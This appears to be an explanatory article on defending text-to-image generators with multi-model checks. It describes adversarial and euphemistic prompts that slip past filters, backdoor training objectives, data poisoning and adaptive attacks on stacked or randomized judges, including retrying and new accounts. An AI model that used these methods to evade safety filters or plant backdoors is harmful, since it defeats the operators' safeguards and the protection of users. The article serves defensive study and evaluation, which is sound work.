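# Detecting attacks on text-to-image generators by checking several models against each other

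## How text-to-image generators are attacked and what a multi-model check does

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that creates an image from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the image tool in ChatGPT. Attackers may want to produce images that the operator forbids, spoil the images that other users get, or plant behaviour that only the attacker knows how to trigger. They can do this through the prompt, the images and captions used to train the model, or the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training.

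A multi-model check tries to detect such an attack by giving the same prompt, picture or training example to two or more models and comparing or combining their outputs. It raises an alarm when the outputs disagree or when the combined result indicates a problem. The term covers a family of designs rather than one standard method, and the designs differ considerably in which attacks they can reveal.

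### From prompt to picture

When a user types "a dog in a park" into a typical commercial service, a filter checks the prompt, a text encoder turns it into numbers, an image model turns the numbers into a picture, and another filter checks the picture before the user gets it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes filters before and after image generation. A large language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies, and the system blocks requests that break them. A separate safety model, which handles text and pictures, then checks all the image generator's inputs and the finished picture.

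*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the middle of the process for Stable Diffusion, whose weights are public. The text encoder turns the prompt $x$ into an embedding $c = E_{txt}(x)$, a list of numbers that represents the text. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of encoders (one for text, one for images) trained to give matching text and images similar embeddings.

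The image model in Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, the developers add random noise to pictures and teach a network to estimate that noise, given the caption. To make a new picture the system starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing some of the estimated noise at each step. It works on a compressed version of the picture, $z$, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. At step $t$ the network makes two estimates, one with the embedding $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the system combines them:

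$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing,t) + s\,[\epsilon(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing,t)]$$

When $s$ is above 1, the system exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, so the picture follows the prompt more closely. The denoising network receives the prompt only through the embedding $c$, so an attacker who can push $c$ away from "dog" doesn't need to modify the network.

Other generators build a picture as a sequence of tokens, small coded pieces of image, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. For each position, the model computes the probability of every possible token given the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens, $p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$, and picks one. OpenAI's price list for GPT-Image-1, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds ChatGPT image model "GPT-Image-1" to API for developers*, gives a rough idea of the sequence length, with 272 tokens for a small, low-quality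 picture and up to 6,240 for a large, high-quality one. Many current systems combine this method with diffusion. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney V8 rolls out with 5x faster generation*, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 include token-by-token components, while Midjourney V8 is purely a diffusion model.

Some checks compare the probabilities that two models assign to the same output. A token-by-token model computes these probabilities as it generates a picture. A diffusion model produces noise estimates, and converting them into a probability for the finished picture takes further calculation and usually some approximation. With either type, the checker needs access to the model's internals, so a customer who receives only the finished picture can use only checks that work on pictures.

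### The generators in service in late 2026

Much of the research on attacks concerns DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, but only Stable Diffusion is still current. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the date for ending developer access to DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, and Notebookcheck reports that the company did so. The DALL-E tool in ChatGPT was due to shut down at the end of August, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*.

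OpenAI's current generator is GPT-Image-2.6, which comes in a fast version (Flare) and a more exact one (Sunburst). OpenAI recommends both as replacements for the older image models it is retiring. GPT-Image-1.5 is scheduled to shut down on 1 December 2026 and GPT-Image-2 on 10 February 2027. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure of 4 billion images a week.

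Google offers the Nano Banana models, Meta has Muse Image, and Midjourney began public testing of V8 in March 2026. In September, Tom's Hardware covered Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1 in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. Qwen Image 2.1 is an open-weight model that anyone can download, and it is small enough to run on an older consumer graphics card.

Stable Diffusion is open-weight too, and still in use. gen-ai.news' *Stability AI, maker of image generator Stable Diffusion, raises $76 million* (2026) describes it as a foundation for consumer apps, research projects and communities that retrain it for their own purposes. Stability AI's image models also gained a new outlet in April 2026, when the cloud platform Heroku added Stable Image Core (Heroku, 2026). Copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded will keep working whatever the company does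 next.

Zhang and colleagues note that researchers built most of the attacks and defences in their survey on Stable Diffusion, because it was open and widely used. The published results therefore apply most clearly to diffusion models with a CLIP text encoder. It is much less certain how far they hold for the mixed designs behind GPT-Image and Nano Banana, since outsiders cannot inspect those models and repeat the experiments.

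### Ways in and aims

An adversarial prompt is designed to make the generator or its filter behave in a way the attacker wants and the operator does not. The attacker needs only access to the text box. Poisoned data are training images or captions that an attacker has altered to change what the model learns. Developers collect much of their training material from the web, so the attacker may only need to publish the altered images there. An attacker can also tamper with the model's weights, either by editing the model file or by publishing a doctored copy of a popular model for others to download.

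Someone with access to the weights can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain word, character or phrase, called the trigger. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The two routes require different checks, because a developer can inspect the training data, while a person who downloads the finished model has only the file.

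Attackers try to make a generator produce forbidden content, wrong content or one fixed image. The table below pairs these aims with methods of attack. Its examples assume a children's site whose operator has banned pictures of clowns.

| Way in | Forbidden content | Wrong content | One fixed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "A circus performer with a round red nose" produces a clown without the banned word | Stray characters after "a dog in a park" produce a picture with no dog | Rare, because a clean generator starts from fresh noise each time |
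| Training data | Clown pictures with the caption "birthday guest" teach the model to produce clowns for an innocent phrase | Cat pictures with the caption "dog" teach it to produce cats for "dog" | Thousands of captions with the same odd phrase, all on one picture of a red umbrella, tie the phrase to that picture |
| Model weights | A doctored model produces a clown whenever the prompt contains the trigger | A doctored model swaps the dog for a cat when the trigger is present | A doctored model returns the red umbrella for any prompt with the trigger |

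Nightshade, a tool that lets artists poison their own pictures against unwanted training, belongs with the cats under the caption "dog".

An attack is targeted when the attacker has one chosen output in view, and untargeted when any wrong output will do. (Zhang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for prompts that get forbidden content past the safeguards.) Untargeted attacks can be very cheap. In one that they describe, by Zhuang and co-workers, the attacker adds a "word" of five random-looking characters to the end of an ordinary prompt. A search procedure picks the characters so as to make the embedding of the altered prompt as unlike the original's as possible:

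$$\min_{x_{adv}}\ \cos\big(E_{txt}(x_{adv}),\,E_{txt}(x_{clean})\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows. The formula involves only the text encoder, so the search can run without generating any images, which keeps the computation low. ATM, an attack by another group, targeted the image instead, trying to make an image classifier mislabel the output. Zhang and colleagues attribute the trouble with that approach to the heavy computation between prompt and image.

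A prompt for forbidden content has to pass the filter and still lead the generator to the banned subject. According to the survey, the defences of 2024 worked to some extent on prompts that named the subject, but less well on adversarial prompts that left out the telltale words. Commercial filters have since become more capable, but prompts that describe a subject without naming it, such as the one for a clown with a round red nose, are still the main concern.

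Backdoors are harder to notice from the outside, and the way attackers make them explains why. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of nine backdoor attacks on diffusion models, write the attacks as variations on one training objective. For a trigger in the text it comes down to minimising

$$a\,\lVert \hat M(y^{*},\epsilon)-w^{*}\rVert^{2} \;+\; b\,\lVert \hat M(y,\epsilon)-M(y,\epsilon)\rVert^{2}$$

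Here $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the doctored one, $y$ an ordinary prompt, $y^{*}$ the same prompt with the trigger in it, $\epsilon$ the starting noise, and $w^{*}$ the picture that the attacker wants. The left-hand term rewards the doctored model for producing the attacker's picture when the trigger is there. The right-hand term rewards it for matching the original model when the trigger is absent. For the attacks that go by the name RickRolling, the benchmark lists $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, so normal behaviour on normal prompts carries ten times the weight. An operator who tries out such a model on a few hundred everyday prompts is likely to find nothing amiss. (The full objective has a further term for triggers in the starting noise, which matters less when users supply only text.)

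The benchmark sorts backdoors by their effect on the picture. One kind returns a fixed image. The others replace an object (a dog with a cat, for example), add an object, add a patterned patch, or change the style (to Picasso's, for example). All but the fixed image count as wrong content, though a changed style is wrong in a much weaker sense than a replaced object. Lin and colleagues also score how well the rest of the prompt survives, because they consider an attack more effective when everything else in the picture matches the user's request. A busy operator has little reason to check such a picture closely.

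### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can calculate which small change to the prompt will move the output fastest in the desired direction. The five-character attack is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and look at the results. Zhang and colleagues describe a black-box attack by Gao and co-workers that tries typing errors, look-alike characters and sound-alike spellings in the key words of a prompt. It compares a batch of pictures from the altered prompt with a batch from the clean one and keeps the changes that make the two batches differ most.

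Open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and Qwen Image allow both white-box and black-box attacks. GPT-Image and Midjourney run on their makers' servers, so outsiders can normally use only black-box attacks against them. This gives limited protection, because an attacker can develop a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one, and many generators share components.

The check is also easier to evade when the attacker knows its models and alarm rule, so a detection figure means little without a statement of what the attacker knew.

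### How to score a check

The detection rate of a check is the share of attacks that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks. People often confuse precision with the detection rate, and the two can lie very far apart, because precision also depends on how common attacks are. With detection rate $d$, false-positive rate $f$ and a fraction $\pi$ of attacks among all inputs,

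$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

If 1,000 out of a million prompts are attacks, a check that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts will flag 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts. Fewer than 9% of its alarms (its precision) are real attacks. At 4 billion images a week, a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 40 million harmless images stopped.

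Published figures do not always fit these definitions. OpenAI tested its Images 2.5 filters on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and reports that an unsafe picture would have reached the user in 1.09% of cases for the Sunburst version and 1.41% for Flare. For Sunburst, 77.0% of cases resulted in a safe picture, which left the filters nothing to catch, and the filters blocked another 21.9%. They therefore stopped about 95% of the cases that did not end in a safe picture, rather than the 99% that the 1.09% figure might suggest. That share was about 99% for sexual content but only about 78% for the category that OpenAI calls nonviolent and violent wrongdoing.

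That 95% is only an estimate of the detection rate, since some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures. OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may contain errors and that some categories have few prompts. The card doesn't include the rate of wrongly blocked harmless prompts for these tests, so readers can't tell from it how much the protection hinders ordinary users.

### The four forms of the check

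The simplest multi-model check has several judges rate the same prompt or picture. A judge is any model that rates an input, as opposed to the generator, which makes the image. Each judge answers a question such as "does this show a clown?", and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as blocking the input if any judge flags it or if most do. OpenAI's arrangement is loosely similar, since either the language model before generation or the safety model around it can stop the request. Several judges can detect prompts for forbidden content, including disguised ones, and forbidden pictures from a poisoned or doctored model. They don't help with the cat in the park, because a picture of a cat breaks no rule and every judge will correctly pass it.

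Catching the cat requires comparing the picture with the prompt. The check gives the finished picture to a vision-language model, which can describe an image or answer questions about it, and tests whether its answers fit what the user typed. This could reveal most kinds of wrong content, as well as the red umbrella, which fits hardly any prompt. Lin and colleagues already use such a model, GPT-4o, to grade the output of their backdoored generators, but they use it to measure known attacks in the laboratory, not to detect unknown ones. A small patch or a change of style is easier to miss than a missing dog because the picture still matches the prompt. Disguised prompts for forbidden content, such as a request for a performer with a round red nose, can slip through for the same reason.

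A mismatch also doesn't prove an attack, because generators make mistakes on their own. When The Decoder asked Midjourney V8 for a horse riding an astronaut, the model failed to produce it. Zhang and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion has trouble with several objects in one prompt and with giving each object the right attributes. A check that treats every such mistake as an attack will have a high false-positive rate on the most demanding prompts.

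Another design sends the same prompt to several generators and compares the pictures. If one generator has a backdoor and the prompt contains the trigger, that generator returns a cat while the others return dogs, and the mismatch makes it suspect. The comparison could also reveal poisoned training data that only one developer used, or a string of stray characters that disrupts one text encoder but not the others. It has to compare what the pictures show, since two clean generators will never produce exactly the same dog or park. This design can also miss forbidden content, because if every generator produces a clown for the disguised prompt, the pictures agree and there is no alarm. The method also takes more computation, since three generators must produce three pictures for each request.

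The remaining form of the check takes place before the generator is trained. Several models inspect the training data, for example by each describing a picture in words, and the developer sets aside the pairs whose caption does not fit the descriptions. This is the form that could reveal cat pictures with the caption "dog". Ordinary safety screening, such as the classifiers OpenAI runs over its training data, is meant to reduce harmful and sensitive material, so it would miss these harmless pictures. Inspecting the data can reveal a backdoor only if the attacker planted it through the data and the inspector has that data. Someone who receives only the finished model has to check its behaviour or its weights instead.

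## Why one model can be fooled and when a second model helps

Suppose the children's site relies on a single judge. The judge gives every prompt $x$ a score $s(x)$ for how likely it is to produce a clown, and the site blocks any prompt whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$. An attacker who wants a clown needs a prompt that meets two conditions at once:

$$s(x) < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad G(x) \in T$$

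Here $G(x)$ is the picture the generator returns and $T$ is the set of pictures the attacker would accept. Few prompts meet both conditions, scoring low and still producing a clown, because the judge's training raised the scores of prompts that lead to clowns. But the attacker needs only one such prompt, and some will exist because the judge was trained on a finite set of examples, while the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited.

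With white-box access to the judge, the attacker can run this search without sending the operator a single request. With black-box access, the attacker has to learn from the site's responses, which is slower, though perhaps not slow enough to matter. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VerifyPrompt*, needed an average of 122 queries to find a prompt that made Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw the wrong thing, and 283 for DALL-E 3, with access only to the finished pictures. (Their prompts only had to spoil the picture. Getting a chosen subject past a filter is presumably harder.)

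Researchers studied the same kind of search on image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture, before today's generators existed. Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') = y^{*},\; C(x') \neq C(x)$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one, $C$ the classifier's label and $y^{*}$ the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change that turns "dog" into "airplane", say. The subscript $p$ sets how to measure the change, for example by the number of altered pixels or by the largest change to any one of them.

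Chow and colleagues ran such attacks on two standard collections of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of animals and vehicles. One family of attacks changed the label of every picture tested. On the digits, the classifier's wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 99.98%, so an operator could not have caught these attacks by looking for answers the model was unsure of.

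The operator can add known attacks to the model's training examples, a method called adversarial training. In the same experiments, this method defended against 81% of attacks on the digits and 61% on the other collection, where it also cut accuracy on clean pictures from about 95% to 88%. The attacker can then search for new attacks on the retrained model.

A second judge adds another condition to the attacker's search, $s_2(x) < \tau_2$, so the prompt has to fall in the blind spots of both judges. This makes the search much harder if those blind spots hardly overlap, but the second judge adds no protection if they coincide.

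### An early test on image classifiers

Chow and colleagues protected their classifier with two groups of helper models. Two networks, each trained on a different kind of noise, first cleaned the incoming picture, because removing noise tends to erase an attacker's small alterations. Several other classifiers trained for the same task then labelled the cleaned pictures. The system combined their confidence scores into a final label or flagged the picture as an attack.

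The system corrected or flagged 94% of attacked pictures, averaged over ten attacks on the digits and eleven on the other collection. On clean pictures, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.6% for the digits and rose slightly for the other collection.

The design relies on attacks failing to transfer: an input built to fool one model shouldn't fool another. Chow and colleagues measured this by giving attacks on the digit classifier to ten other classifiers. On average, an attack that had fooled the original classifier also fooled the second one between 10% and 37% of the time, depending on the second classifier. But FGSM, a quick and rather crude attack, transferred between 57% and 83% of the time. Even the combined answer from the team of models was wrong for 63% of the FGSM pictures, though adding noise removal reduced this to 24%.

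The choice of team made a large difference too. The researchers preferred classifiers with a low kappa, a statistic that is 1 when two models always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On attacked digits, a random team of five classifiers was right 70% of the time, while a team of three with low kappa and high accuracy was right 89% of the time. This partly supports using diverse teams, but one member of the team of three was right 88% of the time on its own. That member was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that is not a neural network. Most of the benefit seems to have come from including one very different kind of model, and the vote seems to have added little.

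These figures are also limited because the researchers made the attacks from only 100 pictures in each collection and built every attack against the original classifier alone. The 94% therefore describes protection from an attacker who does not try to fool the other models.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Chow and colleagues illustrate the value of a team with an example of five classifiers, each right 70% of the time. A majority vote among the five is right 83.7% of the time, and a vote among 101 such classifiers is right 99.9% of the time. Both figures assume that the classifiers' errors are independent, meaning that one classifier's mistake on a picture doesn't change the chance that another gets it wrong.

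The same assumption matters for a filter. Suppose the children's site uses three judges, each of which misses 20% of attacks, and blocks a prompt if any of them flags it. With independent errors, the share of attacks that all three miss is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%. Now suppose that one attack in ten fools all three judges, perhaps because it describes a clown in words that none of their training examples contained. Each judge still misses 20% of attacks overall, so it must miss a share $q$ of the other nine tenths, where

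$$0.1 + 0.9\,q = 0.2, \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{9}$$

If those other misses are independent, the share that gets past all three judges is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{3} \approx 0.101$$

That is 10.1%, more than twelve times the earlier figure. An operator who tested the judges one at a time would not see this difference, because each judge misses 20% of attacks in both cases.

| Number of judges | Attacks missed by all, independent errors | Attacks missed by all, one in ten fools everyone |
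|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

When the judges share a blind spot, almost all the benefit comes from the second judge, and adding more judges of the same kind can never bring the share of attacks that get through below 10%. But if a fourth judge of a different kind caught half of the attacks in that blind spot, the share would fall to about 5%, even if that judge caught nothing else.

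The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration. To find the real figure, an operator has to run all the judges on the same attacks and count how often they fail together. Operators should do this as part of testing before deployment.

### Prompts that disturb only one generator

Some of the best evidence that image generators make independent errors comes from research on verifying which generator an online platform is running. A dishonest platform that resells access to many generators could advertise DALL-E 3 but run a cheaper one. A customer could expose this with a prompt that makes only the real DALL-E 3 go wrong.

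Guo and colleagues designed VerifyPrompt to find such prompts. It starts with an ordinary prompt such as "A photo of a cat" and searches for five extra characters that make the picture match the original words as little as possible, as measured by CLIP. The search also favours characters whose effect depends on their combination, because such an effect is more likely to be specific to one model. The researchers tested this with 30 prompts built on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The more the characters' effect depended on their combination, the less the prompts disturbed four other versions of Stable Diffusion. In one example, the target model produced an excavator while the others still produced cats.

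To test an unknown service, the customer sends the special prompt and has CLIP compare the pictures with the original words. If the average score is within three standard deviations of the real model's average, the method treats the two as the same model. It was right about 93% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 90% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 98% for the Chinese model Hunyuan-DiT and 92% for DALL-E 3. Further training changed a model's response enough that, after 10,000 additional steps, the method could tell a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from the original 93% of the time.

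Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, approached the problem through the border between two concepts. They mixed the embeddings of "a photo of a corgi dog" and "a photo of a bagel" in different proportions:

$$e_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,e_{\text{corgi}} + \sigma\,e_{\text{bagel}}$$

Five generators each produced ten pictures at every step of 0.05 in $\sigma$. All five moved from corgis to bagels, but at different values of $\sigma$. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced a mixture of the two when $\sigma$ was between 0.35 and 0.65. For Dreamlike Photoreal, the range was 0.60 to 0.75.

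The researchers then searched for prompts that lie on such a border for one chosen generator. That generator should return the original subject in some pictures and something else in others, while the rest give consistent results. A vision-language model finds the share $r$ of ten pictures that depart from the original prompt, and the consistency score is

$$C = |2r - 1|$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when all ten pictures agree. A service passes as the claimed model if its score is no higher than the real model's. The method was right in 96% of comparisons on average, with a perfect result for four of the five generators and 80% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The published scores fit just five comparisons per generator, which would make 96% equal to 24 right answers out of 25, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

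Zhao and colleagues also tested an earlier version of VerifyPrompt, which Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had presented in *One Prompt to Verify Your Models*. It was right 60% of the time, whereas the 2024 paper had reported more than 90%. The two groups used different generators and procedures, and the results evidently depend on such choices.

Both methods show that generators can react very differently to the same odd prompt, and comparing several generators depends on such differences. But the researchers had to design prompts specifically to produce them. When Guo and colleagues left out the part of the search that favours combined effects, accuracy fell to between 56% and 74%. Older attacks lacked this feature, and their prompts tended to disturb other generators too. With prompts from one of these attacks, SneakyPrompt, the test recognised Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 92% of cases, but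 only 52% of its positive identifications were correct. An attacker gains nothing by limiting a prompt to one generator, so real attacks will probably transfer more often than these specially built prompts.

Odd strings of characters are also improbable as text, and a language model can measure this. Guo and colleagues did so with GPT-2, an old and small language model. A threshold on improbability flagged all ten special prompts in the test and one of ten ordinary ones. Twenty prompts are far too few for a reliable error rate, but a small model with no connection to image generation seems able to catch this type of attack.

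### Prompts that work on many generators

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a paper on language models, gives a strict definition of transfer. A prompt $p$ transfers from model $f_1$ to model $f_2$ if it produces harmful output in both:

$$c(f_1(p)) \wedge c(f_2(p))$$

where $c$ is true when the output is harmful. For current commercial image generators, *TYPO* (2026) reports that attack prompts developed on GPT-Image-2 succeeded more than 70% of the time on each of the other generators in the study, with no further adjustment.

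Guo and colleagues found prompts that affect a single model, but transfer is high here, probably because the two kinds of prompt work in different ways. Five stray characters exploit an accident in one model's weights that other models don't share. A description in ordinary language exploits an ability that every developer has deliberately trained into its generator. "A circus performer with a round red nose" gets a clown from any generator that follows descriptions well, and it works more reliably on better generators.

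Harmless prompts behave the same way. *PromptEvolver* (2026) describes a method that refines a plain-language prompt until a generator closely reproduces a given picture. Prompts refined on the model FLUX-2-Klein were then used unchanged on two versions of Stable Diffusion, where they kept their advantage over simpler prompts.

Guo and colleagues explain the older attacks in a similar way. These attacks often replace a keyword in the prompt, and the replacement tends to have a similar position in different models' embeddings. In VerifyPrompt, the original keyword stays, and most generators treat the extra characters as meaningless.

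Attacks that transfer reliably between models can also help the defender. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* examines whether attacks on large language models also work on small ones, and whether an operator could use this for defence. An operator of an image generator could try something similar by having a small, fast generator make a rough picture and showing it to a judge before the main generator starts. If the attack works on both generators, the draft will contain the clown too, though the judge still has to recognise it.

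### Why backdoors are different

The contrast between accidents and common abilities also applies to backdoors, where the attacker creates the accident. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose combining several models so that an output appears only if enough of them had a reasonable chance of producing it. They argue that this method may be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

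Suppose there are $k$ models and the method relies on at least $s$ of them behaving safely. By their argument, a backdoor then works only if the attacker has planted it in more than $k - s$ models. With five models and $s = 3$, the attacker must plant the same backdoor in at least three. If each model came from a different company, the attacker might have to break into three companies.

A jailbreak works without anyone planting anything in the model. Kalai and colleagues point to "universal" jailbreaks that work on many language models, regardless of who trained them. If the same jailbreak works on all five models, the method has no safe group to rely on. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the individual models would have to become safer before combining them could help much against jailbreaks.

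Comparing models is most likely to expose a backdoor when the attacker has to tamper with each model file separately. It is less reliable against poisoned training data. If several developers collect pictures from the same websites, one batch of altered pictures could plant the same backdoor in all their models. Copies of a popular open model could also share a backdoor, because one in the original may survive when other people retrain it.

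### Shared text encoders and training data

Two generators that share a component can share the errors it causes. If a second generator uses the same text encoder as the first, the five-character attack by Zhuang and co-workers produces the same corrupted embedding in both. Comparing Stable Diffusion with a retrained version of itself is therefore likely to give little protection against this attack if the retraining did not change the encoder.

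The image network still has some influence, especially when an embedding lies near the border between two subjects. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Openjourney, a retrained version of Stable Diffusion, produced a mixture of corgis and bagels for $\sigma$ between 0.50 and 0.80, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 did so only up to 0.65. Comparing the two models at 0.75 could therefore show a difference. With an embedding far past the border, both would produce bagels.

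A judge can also share a part with the generator. Many checks measure how well a picture fits its prompt using CLIP, the source of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Suppose stray characters in a cat prompt move its embedding close to that of "excavator", so the generator produces an excavator. A check with the same encoder compares that picture with the same altered embedding and may find a good match. Comparing the picture with the original cat prompt would expose the problem, but the operator only has the version that the attacker sent.

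Developers train their models on much of the same web material, so the models are likely to learn similar associations and have similar gaps. In their mathematical analysis of how attacks transfer between models, Guo and colleagues assume that different generators react in related ways to the same change in a prompt, because they all learn to match text with images. Judges are also likely to share gaps if their developers train them on the same public lists of forbidden prompts.

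Research on language models offers some indirect evidence. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) trained a jailbreak detector on one model's responses and tested it on another's. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.95 when trained on one size of the Qwen model and tested on another, the best result of all the pairs. A detector trained on distilgpt2's responses scored between 0.62 and 0.82 on other models. These scores measure how well a detector carries over between models, not whether the models make the same errors. Still, if two models respond so similarly that one detector fits both, the second is unlikely to add much as an independent check on the first.

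It would be sensible to choose models from different developers, with different encoders and training data. With open models, an operator can at least check the encoder. Commercial developers disclose much less, so two products with different names may share an encoder or training data without customers being able to tell.

### An attacker who knows about the check

So far the arithmetic has treated attacks as though they arrived without regard to the judges. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, and its designer looks for the common blind spot on purpose. In terms of the search, the attacker now has to satisfy

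$$s_1(x) < \tau_1, \quad s_2(x) < \tau_2, \quad \dots, \quad s_n(x) < \tau_n \quad\text{and}\quad G(x) \in T$$

Even a low average miss rate can give little protection against repeated attacks. If 10.1% of attacks get past the three judges in the example, an attacker who keeps trying new ones needs about ten attempts on average. If the judges' errors were fully independent, the average would rise to 125, which a computer program could still manage easily. A program that learns from each refusal should need fewer.

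*Transstratal Adversarial Attack* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 85.6% against image generators with several layers of defence, in tests with 14 generators and 17 safety modules. A stack of filters can evidently be weak against an attacker who searches for one input that gets past all of them, even if the product of their separate error rates is low.

One response is to hide from the attacker which models will do the checking. Chow and colleagues had already proposed drawing the team at random from a list of suitable teams. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in *MirrorCheck* and tested it against an adaptive attack. Their system uses image generators as tools to protect vision-language models from altered pictures, but it does not protect the generators themselves.

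MirrorCheck has the vision-language model describe the incoming picture. An image generator, picked at random from a small collection, makes a new picture from that description. Several image encoders, also picked at random, then compare the two pictures. If the attacker has altered a photo of a dog so that the model describes an airplane, the new picture will show an airplane and the similarity will be low. The system also adds a little random noise to the encoders' weights each time, so even an attacker with copies of all the encoders doesn't have the exact versions in use.

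In the ordinary tests, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked pictures per run, this randomised version was right 67% to 99% of the time, depending on the attack and the model it was protecting, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on the captioning models and worst on MiniGPT-4. Fares and colleagues also tried a plain multi-model check, which gave the same picture to five vision-language models and flagged it as attacked if their answers differed strongly. This check was right only 57% to 70% of the time, possibly because different models often describe even a harmless picture differently.

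In the adaptive test, the attacker knew everything about the system, including all ten encoders in the collection, except the random choices made for each picture. The attack therefore tried to fool the average over the collection. With only one encoder, the highest noise level reduced detection accuracy to 71%. With three, accuracy was close to 95% at the two lower noise levels, and with seven or more it was above 98% at every noise level.

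These impressive figures rest on only ten pairs of pictures and attacker's targets. Even ten out of ten would be statistically compatible with a true detection rate of about 74%. The adaptive attack, which was designed to evade MirrorCheck, also did worse than one ordinary attack on the same vision-language model, against which MirrorCheck with ten encoders was right about 92% of the time. This could be due to chance or to differences between the tests, but it could also mean that the adaptive attack was not very strong. All ten encoders belonged to the CLIP family, so a better attack might find an alteration that fools most of them together.

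The random choice also gives a determined attacker something like a lottery ticket. Imagine an image service with ten judges that picks three at random for each request and blocks the prompt if any of the three flags it. A prompt that fools six of the ten judges gets through with probability

$$\binom{6}{3} \Big/ \binom{10}{3} = \frac{20}{120} = \frac{1}{6}$$

Sending that same prompt ten times gives the attacker an 84% chance of at least one success. The service can make this harder by always checking a given prompt with the same three judges, or by limiting how often a user can retry after a refusal. The attacker can still get around the first measure by changing a word and the second by opening a new account.

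## Checking prompts and images for forbidden content with several judges

Ten judges that all work on the prompt can share a blind spot for the same wording. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the judges different material, with one at each stage between the text box and the finished picture. On the children's site, the procedure would run as follows:

1. A language model or text classifier rates the prompt as the user typed it.
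2. A second judge rates the embedding that the generator's text encoder made from the prompt.
3. An image classifier or vision-language model rates the finished picture.
4. The site compares the three verdicts and decides whether to show the picture.

The prompt judge reads the user's own words, which often name the subject outright, but it has to predict how the generator will interpret a euphemism or a string of nonsense. The embedding judge checks the input that the image model receives, so odd spelling is less likely to hide a subject from it. It can't detect problems that arise later, such as those caused by a backdoor in the image network. The image judge checks the result, whatever caused it, but it has to recognise a forbidden subject, such as a clown, in any pose or style, and it can start only when the generator has finished.

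Disagreements between the three can hint at the cause of a problem:

| Prompt | Embedding | Picture | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Flag | Flag | A disguised prompt |
| Flag | Pass | Pass | A false alarm, such as "clownfish on a reef" |
| Pass | Pass | Flag | An accident in the generator, or a backdoor in the image network |
| Pass | Flag | Pass | An attack that failed, or a mistake by the embedding judge |

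A site that blocks at the first flag saves computing time, but the later judges then have no chance to rescue the clownfish.

### Turning the embedding back into words

Even if a prompt is judged safe, the generated image may not be. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, found this problem in DALL-E 3, where a language model revised the user's prompt before image generation. The language model and the CLIP embedding used to generate the image could interpret the same prompt differently.

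Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, built a judge for the embedding itself. They ran 10 million web captions through a text encoder and trained a language model to recover each caption from its embedding $e$. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_0,\dots,y_{t-1};\,e)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the words or word pieces of the caption and $y_0$ marks its start. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each correct word, given the embedding and the words before it. The researchers left unsafe captions in the training data so that the model would have words for forbidden subjects. They didn't need any examples of attacks.

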